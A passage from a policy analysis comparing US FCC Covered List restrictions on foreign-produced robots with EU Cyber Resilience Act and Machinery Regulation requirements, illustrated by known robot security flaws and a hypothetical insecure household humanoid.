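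That waiver excludes hardware changes, even those that would make a robot safer. Unitree says that repairing the G1's remote-control link requires new hardware. If the FCC authorised the current G1 before the listing, shops can keep selling the flawed version, but the repaired one needs an exemption or a separate waiver. A maker would also need one of these to add an independent safety controller to an existing model. The FCC has granted at least one hardware waiver for robots, which lets Intel modify guided vehicles in its own factories for one year, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

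Only the Department of War can exempt a new foreign-produced robot. Companies must apply by 1 January 2028 and disclose their owners, their suppliers, and where they designed the robot and developed its onboard software. They must also submit a plan to expand US manufacturing, with figures for jobs, floor space and investment. Morrison Foerster expects the department to reject almost any applicant that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.

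The FCC granted the first exemptions for robots on 9 September, to four Husqvarna lawn mowers (Vacuum Wars, *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*, 2026). By late October, the exemptions also covered a robotic floor cleaner from Matic and guided vehicles from the South Korean company T-Robotics (Steptoe, *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals*, 2026). Steptoe describes none of the products it lists as a humanoid. The FCC added more exemptions in November (Dreid, *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans*, 2026).

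Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) gives an average decision time of 24 days across robots, drones, routers and inverters. By comparison, Laflamme spent about three months finding a way to break into the G1. The department may have its own intelligence about a company, but 24 days leaves little time to take a robot apart.

The definition of a covered robot has not changed since July. On 20 August the FCC narrowed its Covered List entry for inverters and explained that guided vehicles can count as robots even if they follow fixed paths, according to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). Since 13 October it has refused to authorise certain products containing chips from companies on the list, such as Huawei, wherever the products come from. A presidential proclamation of 28 October ordered trade talks on robots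 and raised the possibility of tariffs, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026).

### National security or market protection

The agencies warn that hostile actors could spy through foreign-produced robots or "remotely commandeer" them, citing the DJI vacuums, UniPwn and the hidden remote access in Unitree's robot dog. Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* suggests that the government may have included vacuums in the ban by accident. Sidley disagrees, because the finding relies partly on a breach of household robots.

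The listing also shields American manufacturers from competition, which some of its supporters welcome. *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes Evan Beard, head of the American robot maker Standard Bots, who is pleased that subsidised foreign robots won't "unfairly dominate" the market. The exemption process also favours American manufacturing, because a company has to promise factories in the US as well as show that its robot is safe to admit. The FCC credits the process with $4.4 billion of promised investment and 4,700 jobs across all the product categories.

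Robert Little, a robotics adviser, defends the listing on security grounds. He argues that banning Unitree alone would not be enough because the Chinese government has authority over every company operating in China. That is a serious argument for restricting Chinese robots, but it doesn't explain why a robot from Germany or Japan also needs an exemption. The wider rule does make it harder for a Chinese company to avoid the listing by moving its final assembly to another country.

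Georg Stieler, another adviser, warns that American researchers will lose access to future low-cost robots before comparable Western ones exist. He adds that years of restrictions on Chinese drones have not produced an American company that can compete in the mass consumer market. China makes more than 90% of the world's sintered permanent magnets, which are key components of many robot motors, so humanoid makers may struggle to replace their Chinese suppliers.

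The effect on sales is hard to predict. Tom's Hardware reports that exports of Chinese civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after DJI's listing. But Rueben Scriven, a market researcher, expects little short-term damage to Chinese humanoid makers because most had not yet entered the American market. *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* (Chen, 2026) describes concern about future models, to which the listing applies.

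US rules could also affect security researchers. The FCC has proposed cutting the number of unauthorised listed devices that a company may import for research from 4,000 to 40. Laflamme used four G1s, so a small laboratory could work within the proposed limit, but it would still need a legal basis for operating an unauthorised radio.

### What place of production leaves out

Where a robot is made doesn't determine whether it shares a Bluetooth key with every other unit, whether an intruder can rewrite its torque limit, or whether its stop button cuts power to the motors. SharkNinja is an American company, and its missing authorisation check would have been just as dangerous in a vacuum built in the United States.

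The listing does more to protect people from the maker's own access to the robot, which secure boot can't block. It keeps the robot off the market, so people who would otherwise have bought it aren't exposed to that access.

The test is a poor match for the danger because it is based on where a robot is built and what its components cost, not on who wrote its software or who runs its servers. A robot built in Texas from American parts would not be on the list even if the company controlled it from servers in another country. The Department of War asks where a company developed its software only if the company needs an exemption.

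The United States is also developing a security label for smart-home products, the Cyber Trust Mark, which would deal more directly with how a product works. But the label is voluntary, and according to Vacuum Wars, the FCC is still taking steps towards it.

### What the EU's Cyber Resilience Act asks of a robot maker

The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost any product in the EU that connects to a device or network, wherever the maker built it. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, a date that the European Commission repeated in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). From then on, a robot maker will have to:

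- sell the robot without any known flaw that an attacker could exploit
- give it secure default settings
- control who can access it, and protect its commands, programs and settings from unauthorised changes
- limit the ways in, and reduce the damage from a break-in
- provide free security updates throughout a stated support period
- run a process through which researchers can report flaws.

The Act also covers cloud software that the maker is responsible for, if the product needs it to perform one of its functions. A missing ownership check like DJI's or Unitree's could therefore break the law even if the robot itself had no flaw.

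Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the support period must normally last at least five years, or longer if owners can reasonably expect to use the robot for longer. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) says the maker is responsible for a product throughout its operational life, but the Act allows that responsibility to end with the support period. The US waiver permits makers to patch listed robots but doesn't require them to. It guarantees that permission for about 29 months after the listing.

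Since 11 September 2026, the EU Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must then send a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to Hunton's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Reporting Obligations Take Effect for Manufacturers*. The final report is due 14 days after a remedy becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* notes that makers must also tell affected users.

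These reporting duties cover robots sold before September 2026, but they leave a large gap because a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone used it without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that an unpatched flaw with no sign of malicious use doesn't trigger the duty by itself. Laflamme's tests would not have triggered it either, because he had permission to attack the G1s he used.

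Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a maker that breaks the reporting rules or its other main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €600 million.

Enforcement is less certain. National authorities check products on the market, but the Act lets makers of most ordinary products assess their own compliance before selling them. Its lists of products that need stricter assessment do not name household robots. Unless a robot falls into another listed category, no one outside the company has to test its security before it goes on sale.

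The Act also protects less against a maker that misuses its own access. It limits unnecessary data collection and lets authorities consider non-technical risks, such as a supplier's exposure to a foreign government. But it doesn't ban a robot from the market just because of where its maker is based.

### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital security in general, while the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, addresses security failures that could injure people. The regulation requires makers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine, even remotely, doesn't create a dangerous situation. They must also identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption.

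The machine must also record both authorized and unauthorized changes to its software and settings. Its control system must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks that could make the machine dangerous, as far as the risks require. If the machine has a wireless control, losing the connection must not create a danger.

These requirements address attacks like IOActive's forged settings file, and they are more relevant to humanoids than anything in the Covered List. But the Regulation requires only "adequate" protection and doesn't specify a separate safety controller or a physical switch that blocks writing. A maker might argue that a signature check on the main computer is enough, although it would not stop an intruder with root access.

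The Regulation may not apply to every household humanoid, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them. A company selling a humanoid to fold laundry and load dishwashers might claim this exclusion. The robot would still have to meet the safety requirements for radio equipment. Under the EU's general product-safety law, makers must also consider whether a malicious outsider could make a consumer product unsafe, but that law is much less specific than the Regulation about protecting safety settings.

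### One robot under both sets of rules

Suppose a company makes a 40-kilogram humanoid for homes. Every unit has the same Bluetooth key, and someone in the street can use it to gain root access. The shoulder's torque limit of 25 newton metres is stored in flash memory that the main computer can rewrite, so the intruder can raise it to 60.

| When and where the company sells it | What the rules do | What they miss |
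|---|---|---|
| US, new model built in China without an exemption | Keep it off the market | The same weaknesses in an American-built robot |
| US, model authorised before 28 July 2026 | Allow sales and, until at least 2029, security patches | They don't require a patch, and they block a new write switch without a waiver |
| US, new model that passes the domestic test | Allow sales once it has an ordinary authorisation | Both weaknesses |
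| EU, October 2026 | Require a report if the maker learns of an attack through the flaw | A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated |
| EU, February 2027, if the Machinery Regulation applies | Also require protection for the torque limit and a record of changes | The full duty to provide updates has not begun |
| EU, from 11 December 2027 | Also require secure access and updates over the support period | Weaknesses that the maker overlooks and no authority checks |

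The US rule is simple to enforce against the Chinese-built model because the company can't get an authorisation, and it works even if nobody has discovered the Bluetooth flaw. But moving production to the United States could make the robot legal without changing its software. If the company applied for an exemption instead, the outcome would depend on whether the Department of War found the weaknesses and considered them serious.

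In October 2026, the EU would do less than the table's later rows suggest. Its radio equipment rules already require internet-connected products to protect networks and personal data, and using the same key in every robot may well violate those rules. But they weren't written to stop an intruder from changing a robot's torque limit.

By 2028, the EU rules would address both weaknesses if the company followed them properly. It would have to replace the shared key, repair the program that gives strangers root access, and protect the torque limit. It would also have to provide a fix for any other flaw it found after selling the robot. A careless company could still declare that its robot complied, and a buyer might not learn otherwise until a researcher or an attacker broke into it.

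In the US, an authorised model can stay on sale with its original hardware for years. In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act applies to each robot that enters the market from 11 December 2027, even if the model was designed earlier, so a manufacturer can't keep supplying new units of an insecure model. Robots sold before that date stay outside the Act's main duties unless someone substantially modifies them. Their owners would have to rely on the manufacturer to issue a patch voluntarily, or on an authority to judge the robot dangerous enough to order a recall.
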